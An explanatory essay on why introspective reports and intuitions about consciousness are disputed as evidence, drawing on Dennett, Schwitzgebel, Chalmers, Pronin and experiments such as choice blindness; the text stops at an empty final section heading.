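# Why introspective intuitions about consciousness are disputed as evidence

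## The claim that everyone is an expert on consciousness

Philosophers and scientists who study consciousness cannot do without introspection, the means by which people judge what their own experience is like, but they disagree about how far to trust it. In his TED talk *The illusion of consciousness*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (2003) traced part of the trouble to the attitude people bring to the subject. When he told other philosophers that he worked on consciousness, they jeered because they thought nobody could explain it. Arguments rarely changed their minds, or anyone else's, and he thought he had worked out why.

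Dennett said that people have strong opinions about video games without considering themselves experts on them. Climate researchers meet plenty of people who are sure what will happen next, and those people probably wouldn't call their opinions expertise either. But with consciousness, each person seems to think, "Simply by being conscious, I know all about this." So when Dennett offers a theory, his listeners confidently tell him that consciousness isn't like that and he has it all wrong. He admitted to feeling the same confidence, which he meant the talk to shake.

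Dennett based this claim on his impression of his lecture audiences and offered no survey to support it. The claim also conflates two kinds of authority. A person might be an authority on how her own headache feels (that it throbs, that it is worse on the left) without being an authority on what headaches are, or on whether a throbbing pain is a process in the brain. Dennett wanted to weaken people's confidence in both kinds of authority, but rejecting a theory of consciousness takes confidence in the second.

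The comparison with video games is also a little unfair. Someone with toothache has something her dentist lacks, whereas nobody gets private information about the climate by having opinions about it. A defender of introspection can therefore grant Dennett's point about climate and reply that consciousness is unique in that having it gives a person access to it. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, says most philosophers believe that consciousness has an experiential component, a state that is like something for the person in it, and a cognitive component, the person's awareness of that state. Being conscious supplies the experience, but expertise would also require the awareness to be accurate, and a good deal more, since someone can know that a tooth hurts without having a theory of pain.

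### Why researchers start from the first person

Researchers can't respond by ignoring what people say about their experience. In binocular rivalry, a standard laboratory effect, each eye gets a different image, and what the person sees alternates between the two, never blending them, even though the input to the eyes stays the same. The obvious way to learn which image the person is experiencing at a given moment is to ask. Even defining consciousness depends on people's access to their own experience. Scientific American's *Why consciousness is the hardest problem in science* recounts that philosophers and scientists struggle to define consciousness without appealing to what it feels like, an appeal that philosophers call "definition by pointing".

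But people disagree about what they experience. Some researchers think that a person constantly feels her feet in her shoes, even when her mind is elsewhere. Others think she feels them only when she attends to them. Introspection does little to settle this, because checking whether she feels her feet makes her attend to them, and the dispute is about what she feels when she doesn't. Early psychologists who hoped to make introspection a scientific method ran into this kind of deadlock, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Introspection* describes as a "my introspection against yours" standoff. They found that science needs public data, and the pure introspectionist programme died out in the 1920s.

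Perception also misleads people, but they can check it. Someone who doubts her eyes can walk round the object or measure it. The philosopher Derk Pereboom, whose argument Frankish (2016) takes up in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, points out that people can't check introspection this way, because they can't view an experience from a second vantage point or measure it with an instrument. Researchers can still compare a report with behaviour, brain recordings and other reports, but these checks are indirect, and researchers have to argue in each case that what they measured bears on the experience.

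### What the two main terms mean

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like for someone to see, feel or think something. That phrase won't help a person who doesn't already have the idea, and Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, argues that the usual ways of defining the term more clearly all fail. The concept doesn't break down into simpler ones. Consciousness can't be defined by what it does, because researchers disagree about what it does, if anything. Synonyms such as "qualia" need the same explanation.

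Schwitzgebel defines phenomenal consciousness by example, as one might explain "furniture" by listing tables, chairs and lamps and then ruling out sinks and doors. His positive examples include the taste of a drink, the coloured figures people see when they press on their closed eyes, an imagined tune, sudden fear on the road, and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fat in the gut, and a person's readiness, before anyone asks, to answer that six times four is twenty-four. They also include a picture that appears for a few milliseconds before another display masks it, even if the picture affects what the person does next. Phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative examples lack.

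The definition is useful here because people can accept it and still disagree about nearly everything else. It doesn't require experience to be non-physical, private or infallibly known (Schwitzgebel guesses that all three are false as general claims about experience). It also leaves open whether we feel our feet in our shoes when we aren't attending to them. It does assume that there is one obvious feature for readers to pick out, and that the feature is real, which some philosophers deny.

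Many researchers distinguish phenomenal consciousness from *access consciousness*, a term from the philosopher Ned Block. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, informally describe the two as what consciousness feels like and what it does. Access consciousness includes verbal report, reasoning and deliberate control of action. Experimenters have studied it far more than phenomenal consciousness, probably because it is easier to study.

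Introspection is whatever process people normally use to form judgements about their own current or just-past experience. This definition is deliberately loose, so that people can disagree about how introspection works while they discuss how well it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) counts a process as introspective only if it aims at judgements about mental states, about only the person's own mind, and about the present or the very recent past. Someone who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror hasn't introspected, and neither has someone who works out why she ended a relationship last month. Philosophers disagree about whether to also require that the judgement be direct, that it detect a state that already existed, or that it take special effort.

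### Three kinds of first-person claim

A hypothetical volunteer in a laboratory sees the letter K appear briefly on a screen and says, "I saw a K." Asked what the experience was like, she adds that the whole screen looked sharp, nearly to its edges. Later she remarks that no brain process could ever *be* that sharpness. She may be equally sure of all three statements, and she might defend each by saying, "I was there, I know what it was like."

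"I saw a K" is a perceptual report, a statement about what a person perceived, or whether they perceived anything. The experimenter knows whether there was a K on the screen and can score such answers over hundreds of trials. But if the K was there and a volunteer says she saw nothing, the experimenter knows that she failed to report it and still has to decide whether she experienced it.

The remark about sharpness is an introspective description, a statement about what an experience is like. Checking the screen can no longer settle whether the remark is true, since a display can be sharp all over without her experience of it being so. The anatomy of the eye is relevant, because the part that picks up fine detail covers only about a thumbnail at arm's length, as Dennett told his audience. But anatomy can't settle the question by itself either, because the remark is about how things seemed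 to her.

Her remark over coffee expresses an intuition about the nature of consciousness, an immediate conviction about what consciousness is or which things have it. No single trial could contradict it, because it isn't about a particular letter or afternoon. Dennett's talk illustrates how such an intuition works. When Lee Siegel, a professor of religion and a skilled conjuror, told people he was writing a book on magic, they asked if he meant real magic. By that they meant miracles, not conjuring, which is the only magic anyone can actually do. Dennett thinks many people treat consciousness the same way. When they are shown how the brain might do it with a collection of tricks, they conclude that the explanation must be about something else.

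The three kinds overlap somewhat. For example, "I saw all the letters, though I can only name a few" is partly a report of what was on the screen and partly a description of how rich the experience was. It still matters to distinguish them, because doubt about one kind does not automatically apply to the others.

Even if people are often wrong about how much of their visual field is sharp, the volunteer may still be right about the K, because she was looking straight at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also warns that people may not introspect different kinds of mental state by the same mechanism. Sceptics themselves treat some introspective judgements as more reliable than others. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have poor access to the causes of their own behaviour, but allowed in the same work that people can know their current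 sensations with "near certainty". Schwitzgebel thinks that confidence about things like the constant feeling of one's feet is often misplaced, but he has no doubt that phenomenal consciousness exists.

The step from descriptions to intuitions needs an argument as well. Frankish separates the claim that people greatly overestimate how detailed and stable visual experience is, which concerns its *extent*, from his own claim that they are wrong about its *nature*. Someone could accept either and reject the other. He thinks the first lends some support to the second, because if people regularly overestimate how much they see, it is at least possible to be under an illusion about one's own experience. That seems right, but it establishes only the possibility. Misjudging how much detail an experience contains is very different from being wrong that it has any felt quality at all, so he needs other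 arguments to show that people make the second mistake.

Evidence that a person's judgments are reliable or unreliable on one subject doesn't by itself show the same about their judgments on another. If a volunteer identifies a thousand letters without a mistake, we have good reason to believe her about letters, but her record doesn't support her view that experience can't be physical.

### The main theories

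A distinction that David Chalmers drew in 1995 underlies many of these arguments. In *The Result of Consistent Physicalism*, Gorbachev (2023) treats it as the start of the present debate. The "easy problems" are to explain what the brain does, such as telling stimuli apart and producing reports. The "hard problem" is to explain why any of this comes with experience.

One recent survey counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. Five come up repeatedly in the dispute about introspection. Supporters of four of these debated at a conference in 2022, and *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) contains their statements. This section uses the volunteer and her K as a common example.

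According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene defends, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes. Neurons with long-range connections amplify the signal for the K in a sudden surge called ignition, and the systems for speech, memory and planning can then all use it. Without that surge, the K remains unconscious, even if the visual areas have processed it thoroughly.

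According to higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state. A representation of the letter K in the volunteer's visual system could guide her hand without her being aware of anything. She consciously sees the letter when a second representation, which need not itself be conscious, monitors or describes the first.

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires less for conscious experience. Signals first sweep forward through the visual areas, and Lamme holds that this sweep is always unconscious, however deep into the brain it goes. In his theory, the volunteer experiences the K when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones and this exchange binds the letter's separate features together, even if the volunteer doesn't attend to the letter or can't report it.

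Integrated information theory (IIT) starts instead from experience. Its supporters list features they consider irrefutably true of every conceivable experience, such as being unified and specific, and then ask what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. They conclude that consciousness is the integrated cause-effect structure of a physical system, so the volunteer's experience of the K is such a structure, not a computation. The theory implies that some non-living systems could be conscious.

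Illusionism, which Frankish named, is the view that experience seems to have special non-physical or ineffable qualities but does not have them. Illusionists agree that the volunteer saw the K and that her seeing it was a real event with real effects. On their view, her mistake is to take what introspection shows her for a simple inner quality, when it is a partial and distorted picture of complicated processes in her brain. Frankish would therefore replace the hard problem with what he calls the illusion problem, which is to explain why experience seems to have such qualities. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), a reply to critics, he grants that people, including illusionists, have a powerful intuition that the qualities are real, but he thinks the rational policy is not to trust it.

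Now suppose the volunteer says she saw nothing, while recordings show signals passing back and forth within her visual areas but no wider surge. Lamme can hold that she experienced the K. By his account, a defender of GNWT might call the letter preconscious and a higher-order theorist might call it unconscious, and all three could accept the recordings. In the 2022 debate, Lamme said the argument becomes "almost a matter of taste", because it depends on which criterion each side uses to define consciousness.

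## Why people feel certain about their own experience

The people in Dennett's audiences may have felt like authorities on consciousness because they are good judges of their own experience. Philosophers since Descartes have argued that at least some of these judgements can't be wrong. But there are also psychological explanations, which imply that people would feel just as certain even if they were often mistaken.

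### Confidence without correction

Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, suspects that people become overconfident about their experience because no one ever scolds them for getting it wrong. If a cook thinks her soup has enough salt, the people eating it can tell her it doesn't, but if she says that her anger feels hot and tight, nobody else can feel it and disagree. Even when Schwitzgebel's wife sees anger in his face that he can't find in himself, he could answer that he wasn't *feeling* angry.

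He compares this to being the only expert in the room, as professors often are. The expert sounds and feels sure of himself until he imagines another authority, or later events, showing that he was wrong. People don't expect to be shown wrong about their own stream of experience.

Schwitzgebel offers this only as a suspicion, without experimental support. It also can't show that people are mistaken, because someone who was always right about her experience would go uncorrected too. But if people would be confident whether or not they were right, their confidence is weak evidence that they are right.

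### The introspection illusion

The psychologist Emily Pronin calls a related habit the introspection illusion. People judge themselves largely by their own thoughts, feelings and intentions and give little weight to how they behave, but they do the reverse when they judge others. For example, Pronin (2006) reports in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* that doctors accept that gifts from drug companies influence other doctors but think they themselves resist that influence.

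People have more access to their own thoughts than to anyone else's. In *The Introspection Illusion*, Pronin (2009) argues that they also value their own thoughts more, perhaps because those thoughts feel direct. She quotes William James, who wrote that a person's own thoughts have a "warmth and intimacy" that other people's lack.

Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, tried to separate having access to one's thoughts from valuing them as evidence. They gave volunteers a supposed test of social intelligence and told all of them that they had done badly. The volunteers were recorded thinking aloud about whether the test was valid. They then rated its validity and how far their score might have biased that rating. Each observer saw one volunteer's marked test and validity rating, and half of the observers also heard the recording. An earlier experiment had shown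 that the bias was real, because people who thought they had failed the test rated it as less valid than people who thought they had done well.

The test-takers considered themselves less biased than the observers considered them. Observers went by behaviour, and the more harshly a test-taker judged the test, the more biased they thought that person was (a correlation of .48). The correlation between test-takers' harshness and their own ratings of their bias was only .17, which was not statistically significant. While thinking aloud, only 3 of the 27 test-takers showed any awareness that they might be biased. Hearing the test-takers' thoughts made no difference to the observers' ratings, even though most of the people who later checked the recordings believed they were genuine.

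The gap between the two correlations is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 27 people, a measured correlation of .17 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −.2 to .5. But a second experiment, in which people compared their own traits with the average, gave a similar pattern (.34 for observers and .09 for the people rating themselves). People also define bias differently for themselves than for others. Pronin and Kugler asked students what it might mean to be biased at roulette after four reds in a row. When the gambler was "you", 68% chose thinking that black must be due over placing a large bet on black, compared with 42% when the gambler was someone called Linda.

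Teaching people about unconscious influences on behaviour seems to reduce their tendency to see themselves as less biased than others. Students who read a short article on how much of people's behaviour has unconscious causes no longer rated themselves as less prone to bias than their classmates, while students who read an unrelated article still did.

These experiments are about bias, which mostly operates unconsciously, so people were unlikely to notice it through introspection. They provide little evidence about whether the volunteer from the last section was right that the whole screen looked sharp.

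The test-takers looked inward, found no wish to protect their egos, and concluded that they weren't biased. Someone who looks inward, finds nothing that resembles a brain process, and concludes that experience can't be one might likewise be mistaking a failure to notice something for its absence. Pronin and Kugler didn't test this, and philosophers who conclude that experience can't be a brain process usually have further arguments.

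### Descartes's certainty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several kinds of special authority. A judgement is *infallible* if a person can't make it and be wrong. It is *indubitable* if she can't make it and doubt that it is true, and *incorrigible* if no one else could show that it is false. (Some philosophers use "incorrigible" to mean infallible.) The lack of correction that Schwitzgebel describes suggests, at most, that judgements about experience are incorrigible, but they could still be false.

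In his *Meditations* of 1641, Descartes tried to doubt everything he could, including whether there was a world outside his mind, and found that he couldn't doubt that he *seemed* to see and hear. "This cannot be false", he wrote, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that readers have commonly taken this as a claim of infallibility.

Schwitzgebel replies that the scenarios philosophers use to cast doubt on the outside world also cast doubt on our judgements about experience. In a dream he can take a seal for his sister and notice nothing odd. If dreamers make judgements that bad, a dreamer might also judge that she is having a reddish experience when she isn't. Similarly, if malevolent neurosurgeons controlling someone's brain can make her see a desk that isn't there, he sees no reason why they couldn't make her judge that she is experiencing red while they suppress the experience.

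He thinks the only reason to call this impossible is a prior commitment to infallibility. That is a little hasty, because it matters whether the judgement and the experience are separate things. If one merely causes the other, a stroke or a surgeon could in principle break the link, however reliable it normally is. An infallibilist therefore needs judgements that can't occur without the experiences they are about, and more recent defenders have looked for such judgements.

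Schwitzgebel grants that it would be hard to be wrong about the redness of a bright red object straight ahead in good light, or about a really vivid pain. But he thinks it would be just as hard to be wrong about the chair one is sitting in. If we set aside dreams and evil surgeons in both cases, "reddish experience now" and "paper in my hands" are about equally secure. He complains that optimists about introspection who argue only from bright colours and vivid pains have chosen cases that favour their view.

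### Thoughts that make themselves true

The judgement "I am thinking" seems to be true whenever it occurs, because nobody can think it without thinking. The same goes for "I exist", and perhaps for "I am thinking of a pink elephant".

Schwitzgebel accepts that self-verifying thoughts are infallible but replies that this kind of infallibility is easy to achieve. The sentence "This sentence has five words" is infallible too, and so is "I'm holding two flags" when a signaller sends it in semaphore, but neither shows any skill at observation. A self-verifying thought would be just as true if it came from bad reasoning, a blow to the head or indigestion, so its truth is no evidence of how well people introspect.

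There are also few thoughts that make themselves true. Thinking "I'm not angry" doesn't make it true, and neither does thinking "my visual field is sharp nearly to its edges". Even someone who is sure that she is thinking of a pink elephant can be unsure whether she is picturing it, saying the words to herself, or doing neither. Schwitzgebel allows that people may know infallibly that they are conscious. That may well be the most important such fact about experience, but people who reject a theory of consciousness are usually confident about much more.

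### Judgements that contain the experience

David Papineau, David Chalmers, Brie Gertler, Terence Horgan and Uriah Kriegel have each defended some form of the idea that a person can't be mistaken about an experience when the experience itself is part of her judgement. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (Mckilliam, 2025) introduces this idea with the example of someone who sips a glass of wine and judges that the taste is *like this*, where "this" refers directly to the taste she is having. In such a case, Papineau wrote in 2002, "there is no real room for me to be wrong". She hasn't given a separate description that might fail to fit the taste, as she would have if she had judged that the wine tasted of blackcurrant.

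Philosophers who accept concepts of this kind disagree about how they work. Papineau proposed a "quotational-indexical" account, on which these concepts work partly like quotation marks. The sentence "'Cat' has three letters" displays the word it is about, and a thought about a taste could similarly display the taste.

In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, Chalmers (2003) argues that when a woman attends to the red she is experiencing, she can form a direct phenomenal concept, which gets its content from that very shade. He describes the concept as having a slot that the present quality fills. If she then judges that the quality she is attending to is *that* one, on this account she must be right, because the same quality determines both what she is judging and what she judges it to be. If the shade changes, what fills the slot changes with it, so her judgement is never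 out of date.

This may sound as empty as "I am here", which is true wherever anyone thinks it. Chalmers answers with the example of Mary, Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist, who knows every physical fact about colour but has only seen black and white. When Mary first sees red, she comes to believe that she is having an experience of *this* kind. That belief would be false of anyone who wasn't having such an experience, so it is informative about the world in a way that "I am here" isn't. The reply relies on an assumption Chalmers states at the start, that concepts of experience don't reduce to physical or functional ones. He suggests that readers who reject it might want to stop there, though he gives them some reasons to continue.

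Chalmers thinks ordinary judgements such as "I am having a red experience" and "I am in pain" are almost certainly fallible, because they apply a concept the person already had to a new case. He therefore avoids the obvious objection that "I saw red yesterday" contains no experience of red and that changing the tense shouldn't add one, since he doesn't claim that it does. Someone can also be wrong that she is *not* having a certain experience. If she forms a direct concept from the colour on the left of her visual field and applies it to the colour on the right, that judgement can be wrong too.

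A person can even be wrong about whether a given judgement is one of the infallible ones. This makes infallibility hard to rely on in an argument, because she may not know which of her judgements have it. Chalmers thinks the infallible judgements may be distinctive enough to recognise, but he leaves the question open and does not use the infallibility claim in the rest of his argument. Schwitzgebel says the claim is so restricted that he isn't sure how much useful substance remains.

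In *Renewed Acquaintance*, Gertler asks the reader to pinch herself gently and attend to how it feels. Gertler argues that some judgements made this way are tied directly to the sensation, not just caused by it. She holds that their justification comes only from the person's conscious states at that moment, and that it is stronger than the justification for any empirical judgement that lacks these features. She calls this view, which doesn't require infallibility, the acquaintance approach, after Bertrand Russell's term for direct awareness of a thing.

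Gertler claims only that *some* introspective judgements are like this. They may be rare, and some people may never make one. She compares her view to the belief that pure reason can establish some mathematical truths, which is compatible with people making plenty of mistakes in arithmetic. As she says, counterexamples can't refute a claim of this form. But her view also doesn't support any particular judgement until someone shows that it is one of the secure ones. The volunteer's judgement that her experience of the screen is *like this* may be one of them, but it doesn't follow that she's right to call the experience sharp.

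### How things appear

Many people find a simpler argument more convincing, which is that a person surely can't be wrong about how things *appear* to her, even when she is wrong about how they are. If a line in a visual illusion looks longer to her, then it looks longer, whatever a ruler would show. And if it seems to her that the line looks longer, then it must look longer to her.

Schwitzgebel thinks this argument depends on an ambiguity between two senses of "appears". In the epistemic sense, the word expresses a hedged opinion. If he says "It appears to me that the Democrats are headed for defeat", he needn't be having any particular experience, such as an image of gloomy Democrats. In the phenomenal sense, the word describes what an experience is like. Someone who knows that two lines are equal can still say that the top one appears longer, without expressing even a tentative opinion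 that it is.

In the epistemic sense, "it appears" reports an opinion, and sincerity may be enough to guarantee truth because people are unlikely to be wrong about what their own opinion is. Schwitzgebel thinks even this needs some explanation. But the conclusion is supposed to be about experience, so it needs the phenomenal sense, which describes how things look to the person. With the two senses separated, "it appears that it appears longer" means something like "my opinion is that the line looks longer in my experience", and that opinion can be wrong.

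His example is a cross with arms of equal length. Some people see the vertical arm as longer, an effect known as the horizontal-vertical illusion. Someone who is told about the illusion and asked whether she has it may hesitate, say yes, then look again and change her mind. She might have the illusion without noticing it, or not have it but report it because she has read that she should see it.

A defender could reply that the lines still look *like this* to her, and that she is only unsure whether "longer" is the right word for it. That may be true in some cases, but it defends only the kind of judgement that Chalmers describes. The original claim, that she can't be wrong about whether one line looks longer than the other, is still false.

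### Where categories and words come in

Not everyone accepts that judgements of the "like this" kind have the structure their defenders describe. But according to Mckilliam, almost everyone agrees that error becomes possible once people sort their experiences into categories and communicate them to researchers.

Chalmers discusses a standard example in which someone who expects a burn touches something cold and briefly takes the sensation to be hot. On his account, if she forms a direct concept, it is a concept of the cold sensation she is really having, and her judgement that the sensation is like *that* is correct. Her mistake is to classify it as hot, using a concept she already had. But "hot" is the part she could report to a researcher. Chalmers doubts that any public word carries the content of a direct concept. Other people can refer to the quality only indirectly, for example as whatever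 she was feeling at a certain time.

A review of Schwitzgebel's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews develops a similar defence. The reviewer, who admits to being "vaguely Cartesian", distinguishes introspection proper, a direct encounter with an experience, from the reasoning people do afterwards. Eyesight shows us chairs but not whether all chairs have something in common, and we don't call it unreliable for that. Likewise, the reviewer blames many of Schwitzgebel's examples on faulty inference and thinks that introspection proper may be about as reliable as the sense of smell. It would still be useful, since a creature relying on smell alone could tell a muffin from a brick, though not twelve muffins from thirteen.

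The distinction between the encounter and the inference is reasonable, but it doesn't justify people's confidence in what they say about their experience, because what they say depends on both. The reviewer agrees that the two together are less reliable than smell or touch, and concedes that the book showed introspection to be less reliable than the reviewer had thought.

People have a real but ordinary kind of privilege in knowing their own experience, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a kaleidoscope. The person looking into one is the obvious person to ask about the colours, but she might be colour-blind without knowing it, or say that the pattern has eightfold symmetry when others who know how the toy works can tell that it is sixfold. Schwitzgebel would grant people less privilege than that. He says he knows that his burrito has cheese in it better than he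 knows how it tastes to him, and when he calls the taste "cheesy" he may partly be inferring this from knowing that the cheese is there.

The judgements with the best claim to certainty are of little use as evidence against a theory of consciousness. Supporters of GNWT and IIT can both accept that the volunteer's experience was like *this*. To contradict either theory, she has to make a more specific claim, such as that the experience was sharp all over or had no parts, and she might be wrong about that. She and the experimenter may also mean different things by the same words. Mckilliam notes that what one person calls a "brief glimpse" another may call no experience at all, and that the wording of the question can change the answer. More trials won't fix this, because each volunteer can keep using the words in her own way without noticing.

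## Errors and disagreements about present experience

Psychologists have good evidence that people are often wrong about why they did something. It is harder to show that people are wrong about what they are experiencing, because nobody else can observe the experience and compare it with their description.

### Reasons and experiences

In one study that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, experimenters laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked shoppers which pair was best. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason for their choice, and when asked about it directly, nearly all the shoppers denied that it had mattered.

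The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but not that any particular shopper's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test individuals. They showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked why they had chosen it. On three trials, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the face the person had rejected.

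People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time and quite dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27%. Counting every sign of detection, including what people said in interviews afterwards, they detected at most 26% overall. This failure to notice the swaps is called choice blindness.

Participants also explained choices they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap found these explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde woman. A few instead fit the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photo wasn't smiling. Johansson and colleagues point out that, on a radical reading, people might be making up their reasons on ordinary trials too.

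But the man who says he liked her dark hair is wrong about why he made his choice, and he has lost track of whom he chose. He needn't be wrong about what he experiences as he looks at the photograph, which does show a woman with dark hair. Schwitzgebel similarly argues, about an example from Nisbett and Wilson, that not knowing why you chose a pair of socks is very different from being unable to tell what your visual experience is like as you look at them.

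Schwitzgebel argues that people make large and lasting mistakes about the most basic features of their current experience, even when they are calm and have time to reflect. Most other philosophers who deny that introspection is infallible have allowed only for brief mistakes, mistakes about fine detail, or mistakes under stress.

### How much of the visual field looks clear

The volunteer from the first section said the whole screen looked sharp, nearly to its edges. Most people Schwitzgebel asks say something similar. When they look at a desk, they think a wide area of it, perhaps a square foot, appears in clear detail at any one moment. But people's precision in detecting shape and colour drops steeply outside the fovea, the central one or two degrees of vision. If people experience thirty degrees of clarity, as many of them suppose, the clear area is at least fifteen times as wide as the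 central region that could supply the detail.

Dennett suggested testing this with a playing card. A person draws a card without looking at it, fixes their eyes on a point straight ahead, and holds the card at arm's length, just out of view to one side. They then bring it slowly towards the centre without moving their eyes. Most people expect to recognise the card early on, and are astonished that it is nearly in front of them before they can tell a jack from a queen.

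The test shows that people overestimate what they can identify out of the corner of their eye, but not, by itself, that they misdescribe their experience. Memory and background knowledge may affect how things look, so a person's experience of the periphery could contain sharp detail that doesn't come from her eyes. She would then be right to call her experience sharp, even though it would be a poor guide to the card. The test may also shrink the area that looks clear, because people must hold their eyes still and don't know what the card is.

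Schwitzgebel therefore relies more on a second exercise, in which people let their eyes roam over the cover of a book while they attend to the parts they aren't looking at. Most conclude, to their surprise, that clarity falls off within a few degrees of the centre, and they admit that they were wrong before. He thinks the mistake arises because people look directly at whatever they are checking. Someone who wonders whether the stapler on her desk looks clear will look at the stapler, and then at the pen. Each looks clear when she checks it, so she concludes that everything on the desk looks clear at once.

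This evidence comes from informal conversations, and Schwitzgebel hopes he didn't browbeat people. Someone who has just failed the card test might agree too readily. But Schwitzgebel argues that his conclusion holds even if he is wrong about vision, because somebody has made a large mistake either way. If experience is sharp over a wide area, then he and the people he persuaded have reflected carefully and reached a false conclusion about it.

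In *Introspective Insecurity*, the philosopher Tim Bayne accepts that the original belief is probably false but doubts that introspection is to blame. He distinguishes direct introspective judgements, which rest on a single act of attention to a current experience, from general beliefs that people build up over time, such as "Much of my visual field is sharp". When the card is slightly off-centre, people say that they aren't experiencing it in sharp detail. Their direct judgements therefore agree with what they can see, and Schwitzgebel needs those judgements to be right to show that the general belief is wrong.

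Bayne's distinction explains the card test well, but a volunteer who says that the screen looks sharp all over takes herself to be describing her current experience, not stating a general belief. She may have inferred it from many separate glances without noticing, and if so, the experimenter's data will include her mistake.

Other defenders say that people are right about what they mean. Ramm (2016), in *Dimensions of Reliability in Phenomenal Judgment*, points out that the eyes normally jump several times a second and that the visual system combines the successive views into one scene. He thinks the belief in a wide clear area may be true of ordinary vision with moving eyes and false only of a fixed gaze. Peels (2016), in *The empirical case against introspection*, says that people really do have each of the detailed experiences they report, and are at most wrong to think they have them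 all at once. Even then, he says, they are right that it seems that way to them.

Peels's last step is affected by the ambiguity in "appears" discussed in the previous section. If "it seems to them" means only that they believe it, the claim is true but gives no information about their experience. If it means that their experience is of a wide, sharp scene, Peels is assuming what Schwitzgebel denies. Ramm's suggestion is better because it identifies something true that people could have meant. It is less clear that they did mean it, since many of them take back what they said.

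### What emotions feel like

Schwitzgebel also asks questions about emotion that he thinks most people can't answer with confidence. Can people be joyful without feeling anything? Do all experiences of joy have something in common, or is joy sometimes a thrill and sometimes a sense of expansion? Is emotional experience just the experience of bodily changes, as William James seems to have thought? Does the feeling of an emotion have a location in the head or chest? Do angry people ever literally see red? Buddhists sometimes say that an emotion passes in moments, whereas Schwitzgebel's English-speaking friends tend to say that it lasts a while. People can answer equally basic questions about cars, such as how many wheels they have, without hesitation.

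These questions mostly reveal ignorance rather than error. Schwitzgebel thinks the difference is superficial, because whether someone guesses or says she doesn't know depends on her mood and how cautious she is. He compares introspection to a secretary, who is unreliable whether he botches the work or never does it. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to use introspective reports as evidence. A person who says she can't tell whether her anxiety is all in her body hasn't given researchers a false report. If people generally hesitated when their introspection was poor, their confident reports would deserve more trust. However, they may describe their visual field without hesitating even when their introspection of it is poor.

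Schwitzgebel returns to the times when his wife sees anger in his face that he can't find in himself, as an example of outright error about emotion. He thinks she is usually right and that he would find plenty of angry feeling if he knew better how to look. Ramm lists other possibilities. The anger may have been unconscious, it may have been only a readiness to snap at someone, or Schwitzgebel may have started to feel angry when his wife suggested it. Schwitzgebel doubts that explanations like these hold every time, but it is hard to see what would rule them out in a single case, since his wife can see his face but not what he feels.

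Bayne suspects that some of the questions have no definite answer. We have separate words for "boredom", "anxiety" and "irritation", but the experiences may overlap and blend. Someone who can't say which of them she is feeling may see her experience clearly enough and only lack a category that fits it. Ramm adds that emotions are hard to learn to classify. A teacher can show a child what turquoise looks like by pointing to a turquoise stone, but nobody can produce tenderness on demand. Trouble with classification may well explain why people struggle to tell boredom from irritation. It does less to explain why they can't say whether an emotion is entirely a matter of bodily feeling, because that question doesn't depend on fine distinctions between emotions.

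### Whether thinking has an experience of its own

When they think of the Prince of Wales, many people picture a face or silently say some words. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a distinctive experience of *thinking* beyond these images, inner speech and accompanying feelings.

In 2002, philosophers of mind spent a week discussing whether thinking has a distinctive experience, along with related questions, at a summer seminar that David Chalmers and David Hoy organised in Santa Cruz, California. In a poll at the end of the week, seventeen participants said that it does and eight said that it doesn't. Some of the eight held that there is no experience of thinking at all, and others held that it consists entirely of imagery. Schwitzgebel, who was there, thinks those two groups differed only over words. As he remembers it, only he and the philosopher Maja Spener said they didn't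 know.

The participants had been thinking all week, so they had plenty of examples to draw on. Nobody would expect them to split seventeen to eight over whether there was a table in the seminar room. If the same answer is true of everyone, at least eight of the twenty-five were wrong about something that happens to them all day. The poll was small, and many of the participants may have had theories to defend, so it is weak evidence of how other people would answer. But expertise and a week of discussion weren't enough to produce agreement among the participants.

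Psychologists had disputed much the same question a century earlier. At Oswald Külpe's laboratory in Würzburg, Karl Marbe asked people to lift two weights, say which was heavier, and then describe what they had experienced. They mentioned various sensations and images but found nothing they could identify as the judgement itself. Karl Bühler later read out aphorisms and difficult questions, waited for a yes or no, and asked his observers to describe what they had experienced before answering. The observers, who included Külpe, described thoughts that came without any image.

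Edward Titchener, who ran the laboratory at Cornell, agreed with the British empiricists Locke, Berkeley and Hume that conscious thought always involves images. Observers at Cornell found faint images and bodily sensations where observers at Würzburg had found none. In lectures he published in 1909, Titchener said that the idea of meaning came to him with a picture of the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something dark.

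Each side could explain away the other's results. Titchener said that the Würzburg observers had reported what their thoughts were *about* instead of describing the experience, and that they had missed the fainter sensations. His opponents could answer that the Cornell observers may have created images by searching for them, as Titchener had trained them to do. More observers wouldn't have settled the dispute, because the two laboratories disagreed about what made an observer good. Measuring performance wouldn't have settled it either, because both theories were consistent with people judging the weights and answering the questions in the same way.

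### The argument from disagreement

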